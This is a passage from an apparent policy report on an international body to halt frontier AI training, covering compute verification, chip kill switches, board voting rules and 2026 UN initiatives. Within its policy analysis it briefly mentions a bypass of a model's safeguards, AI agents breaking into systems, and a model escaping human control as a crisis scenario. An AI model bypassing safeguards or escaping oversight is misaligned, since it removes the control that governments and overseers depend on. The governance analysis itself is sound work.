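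Kaplan has the better argument about what makes a model capable. But neither loss nor capability tests can replace compute as a basis for stopping a run before it starts, and inspectors can check compute without seeing the model. An international regulator could use compute to decide which runs need permission, then use loss and capability tests to decide whether a permitted run should continue.

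### What inspectors might give away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that thorough inspection can itself be a reason to refuse a treaty. A government will limit its weapons only if it can see that its rival is doing the same, but what inspectors see may also give the inspecting side an advantage. A deal needs a level of access that reassures one side without endangering the other, and Coe and Vaynman argue that often no such level exists. One of their cases is Iraq after 1991, where American intelligence used the inspections for its own purposes.

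Inspectors in an AI company might learn training methods that could save a competitor months of work. They would also find out where the data centres are and how the owner protects them, which would help anyone planning sabotage.

This conflict has already limited what outsiders can report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a review by METR, a research nonprofit, of confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

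That may satisfy readers who trust METR, but it is less likely to satisfy the Chinese government, particularly because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Developers sometimes accept a loss of secrecy. Pachocki admitted that OpenAI's scores would show competitors more clearly where it stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. A government might likewise disclose a few numbers and still refuse to show how it trains its models.

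Checks that keep each side's data secret could make more deals acceptable. Some AI chips can already run a program in a protected area, where neither side can see the other's data. An inspector could use this to test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government.

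They also describe a separate secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip, compare the chip's memory with the declared job, and report whether the two matched. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In 2026 IFP was still asking the US government and industry to build prototypes of verification technology, provide hardware to test them on, and build a first fully verifiable data centre.

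Both governments would have to trust any such processor, whoever made it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a whole cluster and the outside world, to avoid the need for such trust. The record would give inspectors raw evidence of how the owner used the cluster, but they would need other methods to show that the use was legal.

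Privacy-preserving checks can protect training methods better than they can protect data centres from attack, because inspectors need some idea of where the chips are even if they learn little about the models. How much else they need to see depends on the rule. Under a ban on large training runs, they only need to establish that no such run took place, and confirming that the connections between chips are slow might be enough. If a treaty instead stops models that fail safety tests, inspectors have to examine the models.

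Scher and colleagues accept that verification under their draft could leak sensitive information. They would start by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, then reduce the visits as tamper-resistant hardware became available. The risk of leaks would therefore be greatest in the first years, when the two governments would probably trust each other least.

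## What would make the body itself trustworthy?

A body that can only stop AI development can still help choose the winner of a race between two companies by halting one of them. With 100,000 H100 chips, a developer can finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, so a thirty-day halt on one company gives an equally equipped rival time for a whole run. This weakens the case for a stop-only regulator, which assumes that a body without AI of its own has little power over AI. A government that controlled the body could have inspectors find problems only in other countries' models. The government would then gain much of what it could have gained from owning the technology, provided that the developers it spared were willing to serve it.

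On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) confirmed the shutdown. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen the method used to find a few minor software flaws that were already known, and said other public models could find them without a bypass.

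The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the government imposed and reversed the 18-day suspension at its own discretion, without a statutory process.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the order covered the use of finished models rather than training. But if the company's account is right, the government shut down one firm's products over something that competitors' products could also do. An international body could do the same without owning any AI. Barring it from owning or using AI wouldn't prevent favouritism, so the treaty would need other safeguards.

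### A switch for every chip or none

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, proposes a switch that would make favouritism very difficult. It would let the world cut its available computing by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to gain time to prepare. He would first make people legally liable for harm their AI does, and would want the switch only if that wasn't enough.

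Manufacturers would build a small trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. Once a week, three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, would each digitally sign a message allowing the industrial hardware to run, and it would stop if any of the three signatures were missing. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check.

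Because the signed message would not name any device, every data centre could use the same signatures, so the three bodies couldn't keep one company running while they shut down another. They might still try to pass signatures secretly to a favoured country. To prevent this, the hardware could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. Governments would find it hard to exempt their armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a disaster involving superintelligence.

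However, if inspectors found a forbidden training run in one country, the three bodies could switch it off only by also switching off industrial AI hardware in hospitals, banks and companies everywhere. They would be unlikely to do that over an ordinary violation, and the violator would know it. The switch would be useful if frontier AI as a whole looked dangerous, but it would be a poor way to enforce a compute threshold.

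Any one body could also stop the world's industrial AI hardware by refusing to sign. Suppose each has a 1% chance a year of failing to sign because of a cyberattack, a budget dispute or a political threat. Over ten years, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. If any two signatures were enough, the chance of two bodies failing in the same year during that decade would be about 0.3%, if the failures are unrelated. But under that rule, a government that controlled two bodies could prevent any halt.

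Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study a more flexible version, in which a processor attached to each AI chip would enforce rules signed by several governments, for example by refusing to train a model above a threshold. They warn that a government that had secretly broken the lock on its own chips could withhold its signature and disable everyone else's chips. A country that designed the lock might also leave itself a hidden way in. To guard against this, two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the chip would shut down if the two disagreed.

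A rule that applies to every chip can still be unfair. Aarne and Petrie's example is a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one country. Similarly, a halt that covers everyone favours whoever is ahead when it begins.

They suggest always allowing small clusters and some approved work, such as running models already confirmed to be safe. That would make a worldwide halt much less harmful to hospitals and businesses, though someone would have to decide which work to approve. Buterin calls his own switch a temporary stopgap, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer now. The switch also wouldn't affect chips already sold without the lock.

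The body could instead halt a class of training runs. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets its technical body pause either a single run or a class of them. A treaty could make class-wide orders the norm, with an order covering, for example, every run above 10^25 FLOP that used a particular new method. Officials might still define a class that contained only one developer, so an order affecting a single developer should need more votes. Class-wide orders would be less even-handed than Buterin's switch, but the body could use them without shutting down everything else.

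### A narrow mandate

Once governments had a way to stop AI, some would want to use it for other purposes, such as winning a trade dispute or suppressing an unwelcome product. A narrow mandate guards against this by listing the only grounds on which the body may act. Aarne and Petrie would limit the mandate to genuine threats to international security, and suggest that governments also write protections against abuse into their own laws or constitutions.

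*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) compares nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls. In each case, regulators intervene at a particular decision without restricting knowledge. For instance, they restrict uranium enrichment but not uranium chemistry. For AI, that would mean controlling the start of a large training run or the release of a model.

Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict research, to stop better algorithms from undermining the compute limits. Their technical body would also keep a list of permitted techniques, and only these could be used in training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Officials would decide which methods were lawful, and could favour some companies by permitting the methods they used. A narrow mandate is probably enough for a halt of a few years, but one lasting several decades would need the wider powers, which would be easier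 to abuse.

Exemptions need as much control as halts. A developer allowed to exceed the training limit could do work its rivals could not. The body should publish every exemption and offer the same terms to anyone who qualifies.

### Who sits on the board

A board of only host states could overlook its members' violations while restricting everyone else. The Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose, initially just the United States and China, could invite other countries to its debates but would not have to give them a vote. It could also amend the treaty by its own consensus, without other members ratifying the change. A country that joined to stop superintelligence might find that the two leading powers had weakened the ban.

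Trager and colleagues would give seats to countries with frontier AI, countries without it, technical experts and civil society groups. The experts and civil society groups could expose a private bargain between governments. But a government could nominate academics who depend on it for funding. It might be safer to give experts full access and the right to publish a dissent, and leave votes on halts to governments that are accountable for them.

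More members don't always make a board safer. Aarne and Petrie point out that if every government must approve a new restriction, the one most willing to take risks effectively sets the rules. They suggest that smaller countries could act together as a single approver, which would give them some influence without adding dozens of vetoes.

### Emergency halts

A board might take weeks to agree, while a large cluster can pass a compute threshold in hours. Someone has to be able to act before the board does, but that person could abuse the power. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) offers a model designed for a single national project under a board set up by the US Congress. Any member of staff worried about an imminent and extreme risk could trigger a first halt, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Before training resumed, the technical team would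 have to present a safety case to the board.

An international body might let the chief inspector at a site order a halt of up to three days and the director-general order one of up to fourteen, while only the board could order anything longer. Nobody should be able to order a second emergency halt on the same evidence, since repeated short halts could otherwise add up to a long one without a vote.

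A short halt costs little compared with the danger it might prevent. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, a cluster of 100,000 costs roughly $3.1 billion. Spread over four years of use, that is about $2 million a day, so three idle days cost about $6 million and thirty cost about $64 million. The developer can usually save its progress and resume. But a company about to release a product could lose far more than the cost of idle chips if a rival released first, which is why long halts need a higher authority.

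### Inspectors who don't decide

If the people who vote on a halt also control the inspectors, they can press for the findings they want. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections, sets the budget, judges disputes, and can appoint and dismiss the director-general. The director-general serves four years and can be reappointed once. Someone hoping for a second term would have good reason not to embarrass Washington or Beijing. A single, longer term would be better, with dismissal only for misconduct.

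The UN's scientific panel on AI faces a similar problem, although it only writes reports. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggests that experts draft the main report and a separate advisory council review it and add footnotes. Governments could then object in public without rewriting the findings. At the UN climate panel, governments approve the summary of each report line by line. Tucker and colleagues call this the sharpest problem for that panel's independence.

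An AI inspectorate could publish its findings before the board voted, with sensitive details removed. It should also report disagreement among its inspectors, because a board deciding whether to stop a training run needs to know if a third of them doubt the evidence. Tucker and colleagues criticise the UN panel for presenting a broad consensus while noting only that "no member endorses every point".

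### Staff and money

Governments and companies can also influence an inspectorate through its budget and its employees' careers. Scher and colleagues propose that only Executive Council members fund the body, so at first either the United States or China could cripple it by withholding money. The body could survive a boycott if all members paid, each member's share were capped, and it held two years' spending in reserve. With a tax on AI chips, the body would not have to ask governments for money every year. But it would lose income whenever it reduced chip sales, which would give it a reason to be lenient.

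The UN panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel doesn't say how much each gave or on what conditions, though they don't claim that donors have captured it. They recommend pooled funding, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and rules that make members step aside when they have a personal stake.

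An inspectorate would also need to employ its own staff, because governments used the inspectors they lent to the UN Special Commission in Iraq to gather intelligence. It would have few people to choose from, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. A ban on hiring anyone who had recently worked for a developer would exclude most people with current knowledge. It would be more practical to keep new inspectors off cases involving their former employers, and to pay inspectors for a year or two after they leave the inspectorate if they agree not to join a developer.

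Independence from governments may be harder to agree on than independence from companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating its experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Countries with few AI experts of their own could reasonably fear that an independent body would be full of Americans and Europeans.

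### Protecting secrets

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would see everything the technical body learned, so a developer in France or India would have to open its records to the governments of its strongest competitors. Collecting less information would limit what the body could leak.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one way to do this. Devices on a data centre's network record what its computers are doing. The owner keeps the records, and the inspector gets only signed hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. The codes don't reveal the data, but if the owner alters a record, it will no longer match its code. The inspector can then choose records at random for a secure computer to examine, and that computer reports only what both sides agreed in advance to disclose.

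Random checks can be effective even if inspectors see very little. If 1% of the records come from a forbidden training run and the inspector picks 300 at random, the chance of including at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The secure computer would still have to identify that record as part of a forbidden run, and random checks can't find an undeclared data centre.

### Appeal to a court

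A right of appeal guards against orders that are mistaken or dishonest. Anthropic would have found it hard to contest the facts behind the June directive, because the letter didn't include them. A treaty could require the body to give written reasons within two days and let the developer or its government appeal to a panel of judges.

Judges can decide whether the body had the authority to act, followed its procedures and had enough evidence, though they are poorly placed to decide whether a model is dangerous. They could also ask whether the body had treated similar developers alike, and make it produce its records of comparable cases. Checking for equal treatment would be the most direct protection against the body halting one developer's work while letting a similar developer continue.

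If the judges found a halt unlawful, the developer should get compensation. The money should come from a separate fund that all members pay into. Otherwise one large award could use up the inspectorate's budget and make inspectors afraid to order another halt.

### Expiry and renewal

Emergency powers can outlast the emergency, so people who fear that a world regulator would lead to tyranny have good reason to want its powers to lapse. Halts and exemptions should therefore expire, but the inspectorate's mandate should not, because a veto could block its renewal. Scher and colleagues give their treaty no end date but require a review conference every three years.

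In the scheme Aarne and Petrie describe, each set of rules on the chips might last three months. Every approving government would have to sign a new set, but a majority could extend the old one, so no single government could shut down the chips by refusing to agree. But if an extension needed only a few signatures, governments could accept stricter rules in public and secretly renew the looser ones for their own data centres. Requiring a majority and publishing every extension would make this much harder.

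### Terms of exit

The right to leave protects members if a rival captures the body, but it also lets a country that still has its data centres restart the race whenever it chooses. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a country would do this.

Give the existing balance of power a value of 1, winning the race 1.5, losing it 0 and a catastrophe −1. Suppose that leaving restarts the race, that the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that otherwise the country that left first has a 75% chance of winning. Leaving is then worth

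0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.91

which is less than the 1 it gets by staying. If its head start raised its chance of winning to 90%, leaving would be worth about 1.12, and the country would go. Exit terms should therefore reduce the head start, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does by making a departing member give up its large clusters.

The figures 1.5, 75% and 10% come from Aarne and Petrie, and the values for losing and catastrophe are only illustrative. The result also depends heavily on how much a government values winning. A government that valued it at 2 would leave even with a 75% chance, because leaving would be worth 1.25. The model supports strict exit terms, but it can't show that any particular government would accept them or stay.

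### Twenty votes, counted five ways

Suppose the board has 20 members, including two host states, A and B. Inspectors report that a company in A is conducting a forbidden training run, and the board must decide whether to uphold the finding and order a long halt. Every member entitled to vote does so.

| Rule | Votes needed to halt A | Who can block a halt | Who can abuse the rule | Would a host join? |
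|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, with a veto for each host | 11 of 20, with neither host against | A alone, B alone, or any ten members | Either host, to protect itself or a friend | Yes |
| Simple majority, accused voting | 11 of 20 | A and nine others | Any 11 members | Probably not |
| Two-thirds, accused excluded | 13 of 19 | Any seven members | Any 13 members | Perhaps, if it has enough allies |
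| Double majority of hosts and others, accused excluded | B and ten of the 18 non-hosts | B alone, or any nine non-hosts | B, by dropping a true case or backing a false one with ten others | Probably not |
| Finding stands unless three-quarters overturn it, accused excluded | None, once inspectors report | Any 15 members | Inspectors, with any five members | Not for halts, perhaps for inspections |

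Suppose A has five allies on the board, B has seven, and six countries belong to neither side. Under a simple majority, B and its allies have eight votes and need only three of the unaligned countries to halt A, even on weak evidence. B might win them over by offering them cheap chips. Under the two-thirds rule, B would need five of the six, which is much harder. But A could then escape a justified halt by persuading two of the six.

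The double majority works badly with only two host states, A and B. If A is accused and keeps its vote, it has a veto, because a majority of two means both. If A loses its vote, B alone decides for the hosts and could block a genuine case in return for A's silence about B's own violations. The rule would make more sense with five or six hosts, because no single rival would decide the hosts' side of the vote.

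The chemical weapons treaty requires a three-quarters vote to block a challenge inspection. Requiring the same majority to overturn a finding would prevent governments from burying it. To overturn a finding against it, A would need its five allies, all six unaligned countries and four of B's allies. But the rule would also let B's side keep a false finding against A in force, and A's side could do the same to B. Whoever controlled the inspectors would have most of the power. That may be acceptable for deciding whether to inspect a building, but it is dangerous for deciding whether to shut one down.

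No single voting rule suits every decision. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends simple majorities for lower-risk, reversible decisions and supermajorities for more serious ones. An AI treaty could let inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the board objected, and require a two-thirds vote, with the accused excluded, to order a long halt. Support for military force should require an even larger majority, and the hosts should probably keep their veto over it.

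### Safeguards that work against each other

An order to halt a run should take effect at once, because a forbidden run could finish before a court heard the case. The order should lapse unless judges hear the developer's appeal within, say, ten days, because a wrongful halt could do its damage if the appeal took a month. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* finds automatic consequences more effective than discretionary ones, and they also leave officials less room to favour anyone. But they penalise a developer just as quickly when the finding is wrong. They therefore suit a breach that inspectors can measure, such as passing a compute threshold, better than a disputed judgement about what a model might do.

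Secrecy also makes appeals harder. A developer can't answer evidence it hasn't seen, but the evidence may come from an employee who would be in danger if identified, or from an intelligence agency that won't reveal its methods. Judges could examine the evidence in private and appoint an independent lawyer to challenge it for the developer. This would be fairer than no hearing, although the public would still have to trust people it couldn't check.

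Independence and consent are the hardest to reconcile. A host state has the least reason to join a body whose staff, budget and votes it can't influence. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on something close to a veto, though they think a government might accept a supermajority if it didn't know whether it would ever be outvoted. The United States and China don't have that uncertainty, because they can already see that they would be the main targets.

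One possible compromise would let a host state block a long halt on its own territory, but not an inspection, the publication of a finding, or a first halt of fourteen days. The state could still finish a forbidden run after the fourteen days, but other governments would by then know what it was doing and have had two weeks to respond. This would give the body much less than the power to stop AI, but more power over either country than any international body has now.

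## Could such a body be created in time, and who would join?

Even a body with those limited powers would need a treaty, and treaties on dangerous technologies have usually taken years. The table measures each treaty from the first serious proposal or round of talks to the month it took effect. The last column shows when an AI treaty would take effect at the same pace, counting from September 2026, when about 20 governments asked UN members to consider an international institution for frontier AI.

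| Treaty | First proposal or talks | Open for signature | In force | Total time | Same pace for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months | May 2030 |
| Montreal Protocol | January 1982 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 7 years | September 2033 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 11 years 5 months | February 2038 |
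| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years 1 month | October 2043 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. For the IAEA, the starting date is that of Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, and for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it is that of an Irish proposal at the UN. Governments had discussed chemical weapons for more than a decade before they set up a formal working group in 1980. But even at the pace of the fastest of the four, an AI treaty would not enter into force until 2030.

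Agreeing on a text took most of the time needed to bring past treaties into force. Ratification then took nine months for the IAEA Statute, 15 for the Montreal Protocol, 20 for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and 51 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspections can start even later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970, but the IAEA's Board approved the standard inspection agreement only in April 1971, and each country then had to conclude its own. An AI treaty might also have to wait for the secure processors that some verification plans need.

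### How long governments may have

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). It now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. It gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

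Other evidence points to a slower pace. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress and said people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress.

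If governments signed a treaty in November 2027, when Guterres's one-year deadline expires, and ratified it as fast as the IAEA Statute, it would take effect in August 2028. At the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would take until early 2032. Both dates are too late if the AI Futures Project is right that automated research will arrive in 2027, but they might be early enough if it is still a decade away. Governments can't tell which is true, so a faster route is worth some loss of quality.

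### What governments have proposed

In August 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence. Tanner and colleagues report that its co-chairs made no policy recommendations, to keep the panel out of politics. The Global Dialogue brings governments together to talk, and its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Tony Oweke, who helped create both bodies as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that UN members could give them "more teeth" only at a review in 2027 or 2028. Governments can propose other resolutions in the Assembly at any time, but the Assembly can't legally require anyone to stop training a model.

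Finland and Norway's appeal for mandatory testing is more ambitious. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to consider a new international body to write standards, help with verification and bring governments together "when capability thresholds are crossed". The text does not mention any power to make a developer stop if it crosses a threshold.

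Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a treaty in a speech to the General Assembly on 26 September. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) quotes him as wanting to explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He also thought an international institution might do for AI some of what the IAEA does for nuclear technology and the International Telecommunication Union does for telecoms. But he considered it "too late to call for a halt", because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. He compared the safeguards he wanted to brakes and traffic lights, which let people drive fast without crashing.

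France promotes the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (November 2026). President Emmanuel Macron argues that companies should have to accept the call's principles to get access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

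Macron made that argument in a video message to a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Guterres asked governments at the summit to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He proposed that it include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He said the purpose was "not to stop innovation". The next day he told the Security Council that the oversight should be "credible and independent", Xinhua reported, but he did not describe an institution to carry it out. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

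The summit's declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is mainly an appeal for more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua. Many governments share that priority. In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A treaty that offered only restrictions would therefore have trouble attracting them.

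| Initiative | What it does or would do | Support | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue | Brings governments together | 163 delegations, July 2026 | Open to both |
| Finnish–Norwegian Call | Asks for a body to set standards, help verify them and convene governments | 20 countries and the European Commission on 21 September 2026; 21 countries the next day; later more than 30 | Neither signed in September |
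| Paris Call | Promises testing and shared alerts | Six countries and ten companies on 9 November 2026; 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders by 23 November | Neither signed at the launch |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Would promote cooperation on AI | 29 countries signed the founding agreement, July 2026 | China's proposal |
| US–China incident channel | Would report AI incidents | Announced September 2026 | Both |

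None of these initiatives would create a stop-only regulator. The Finnish–Norwegian Call comes closest because it includes verification, but Britain, France, Japan and India also did not sign it (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, so the signatories had less than 10%.

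### What the great powers said at the Security Council

On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Council that AI companies were choosing to race. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

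Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). He also objected to talks that might lead to regulation later, saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, 2026, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*). That would rule out the usual way of building a treaty, in which governments start with discussion and add obligations later. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts this position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

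China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and said humans must always make the final decision in military uses of AI. He also criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose sides, and defended each country's right to choose its own AI products, according to Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). His position is more favourable to international rules than the American one, but it includes no offer to limit training or admit inspectors.

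Among the other permanent members, France asked governments to write common rules within the UN. Britain said it would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Russia wanted each country to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). So only two of the five permanent members clearly supported common rules, and neither is a leading host state.

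### China's organisation, and the choice of forum

China has its own proposal, a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang suggested in July 2025 and which China plans to base in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to work together on innovation. Tanner and colleagues see it as part of an effort to build an alternative set of institutions for AI governance. As described so far, it would give China influence over countries that want access to AI, but it would not give those countries influence over Chinese developers.

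Balakrishnan thinks China's attitude comes partly from missing the industrial revolution and going through more than a century of humiliation. He says it has "absolutely no intention of missing it again". Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) say in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. This objection would be a bigger problem for a treaty based on testing models than for a limit on compute.

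The two governments also disagree about where to negotiate. China prefers the UN and objects to closed groups. The United States rejects UN control and builds its own groups, such as Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains with 24 signatories. Other countries don't have to choose. Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the EU all joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and their leaders signed the Finnish–Norwegian Call three months later. They could carry proposals between the two sides, but the forum the two host states have agreed on for discussing AI risks directly is their own bilateral dialogue. In September, according to ChinaTechNews, each government said the dialogue's purpose was to "exchange views".

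### A short treaty first, limits later

A framework convention sets out principles and creates institutions, and members add the hard limits in later protocols. Governments that can't agree on a compute threshold can still agree to hire staff, share incident reports and test ways of verifying a limit.

The time between a framework convention and binding limits can vary by many years. Governments signed a framework convention on the ozone layer in Vienna in March 1985, and the Montreal Protocol's limits took effect less than four years later. They signed the UN climate convention in June 1992, but the first protocol with binding limits on emissions took effect only in February 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Both conventions were easy to agree on because they required little of their members. An AI convention might develop as the climate treaty did, since the host states would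 expect its protocols to restrain an industry they want to expand.

The Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening limits is also worth copying. If members can't reach consensus, two-thirds of them, including majorities of both richer and poorer countries, can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The change binds every member about six months later, without ratification. Compute thresholds will need frequent revision as algorithms improve, so an AI treaty that required ratification for every change would soon be out of date, and even a six-month wait may be too long.

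### Starting before ratification

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, countries can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Eight countries began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way in January 1948. It stayed provisional until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

Verification can also start before a treaty takes effect. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has been open for signature since 1996, but it can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Its preparatory commission has still built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. A preparatory commission for AI could start a chip registry and train inspectors while governments were still arguing about the limits.

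Provisional commitments, however, are easier to abandon. Unless the treaty says otherwise, a country can end them by giving notice that it doesn't intend to join. An American president might also accept some obligations without the Senate, but the next president could drop them, as happened with the Iran nuclear deal. Provisional application would suit inspections and incident reports better than a halt to training, because a country that had stopped would want to know that its rival couldn't resume the next day.

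### A small coalition, or no treaty at all

A treaty can take effect with a few members if its terms allow it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other countries. France and China stayed out until 1992. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 countries, but they had to account for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it first controlled.

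If an AI treaty similarly required its members to hold, together, more than 25% of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers before it took effect, the United States could block it by staying out. A treaty with no such condition could take effect without either host state, but it would then limit almost no frontier training.

The smaller coalition would still have some leverage. The European Union could make access to its market depend on following the coalition's rules, as Macron suggests. The Netherlands, which signed the Finnish–Norwegian Call, could withhold ASML's chipmaking machines but would be reluctant to do so against an ally. China would probably see such a group as one of the small circles it criticises. A coalition could therefore build and fund the institution, but the host states would need a separate reason to join.

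Governments can move faster without a treaty. In April 2009, less than seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate financial regulation, but the Board had no legal power to compel its members. The Security Council can act faster and give binding orders. It ordered inspections in Iraq on 3 April 1991, and IAEA inspectors were at work there by mid-May. But Iraq had just lost a war, and no permanent member of the Council was willing to protect it.

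### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, a London think tank, doubt that better summits or clearer principles will overcome these obstacles. They argue that rapid progress may be possible only after a crisis makes the consequences of doing nothing too serious to ignore. A crisis leaves less time for decisions, concentrates authority and makes it harder for individual governments to block action. Their examples of a possible AI crisis include frozen financial markets, autonomous weapons that cross an agreed line, and a model that escapes human control.

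The Chernobyl disaster supports part of the argument. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. A treaty requiring countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents opened for signature exactly five months later and took effect on 27 October. But it required only notification, which nobody much minded. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which addressed the causes of the disaster by setting obligations for running reactors, did not take effect until October 1996.

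The AI incidents of 2026 have had a similar effect so far. After AI agents broke into companies and government systems, the United States and China agreed to tell each other about incidents, but neither agreed to a limit. The incidents did little lasting damage, so they don't show how governments would respond to a disaster.

Wilkinson and colleagues find that the response to the 2008 financial crisis worked best where institutions already existed, the causes were well understood, and all the major economies suffered at once. An AI crisis might meet none of these conditions. If an American agent damaged Chinese banks, China might suspect a deliberate attack and speed up its own AI programme. A loss of control over a superintelligence might leave nobody able to write the rules afterwards.

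Syria in 2013 may be the best example of a quick response. A sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus on 21 August. Within four weeks, Russia and the United States had agreed on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria had promised to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention before it formally took effect there. Inspectors arrived on 1 October, less than six weeks after the attack. The treaty and the inspectorate had existed for 16 years, so neither had to be created. Syria was also a weak country under threat of attack, and it hid part of its programme.

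### The danger of crisis rules

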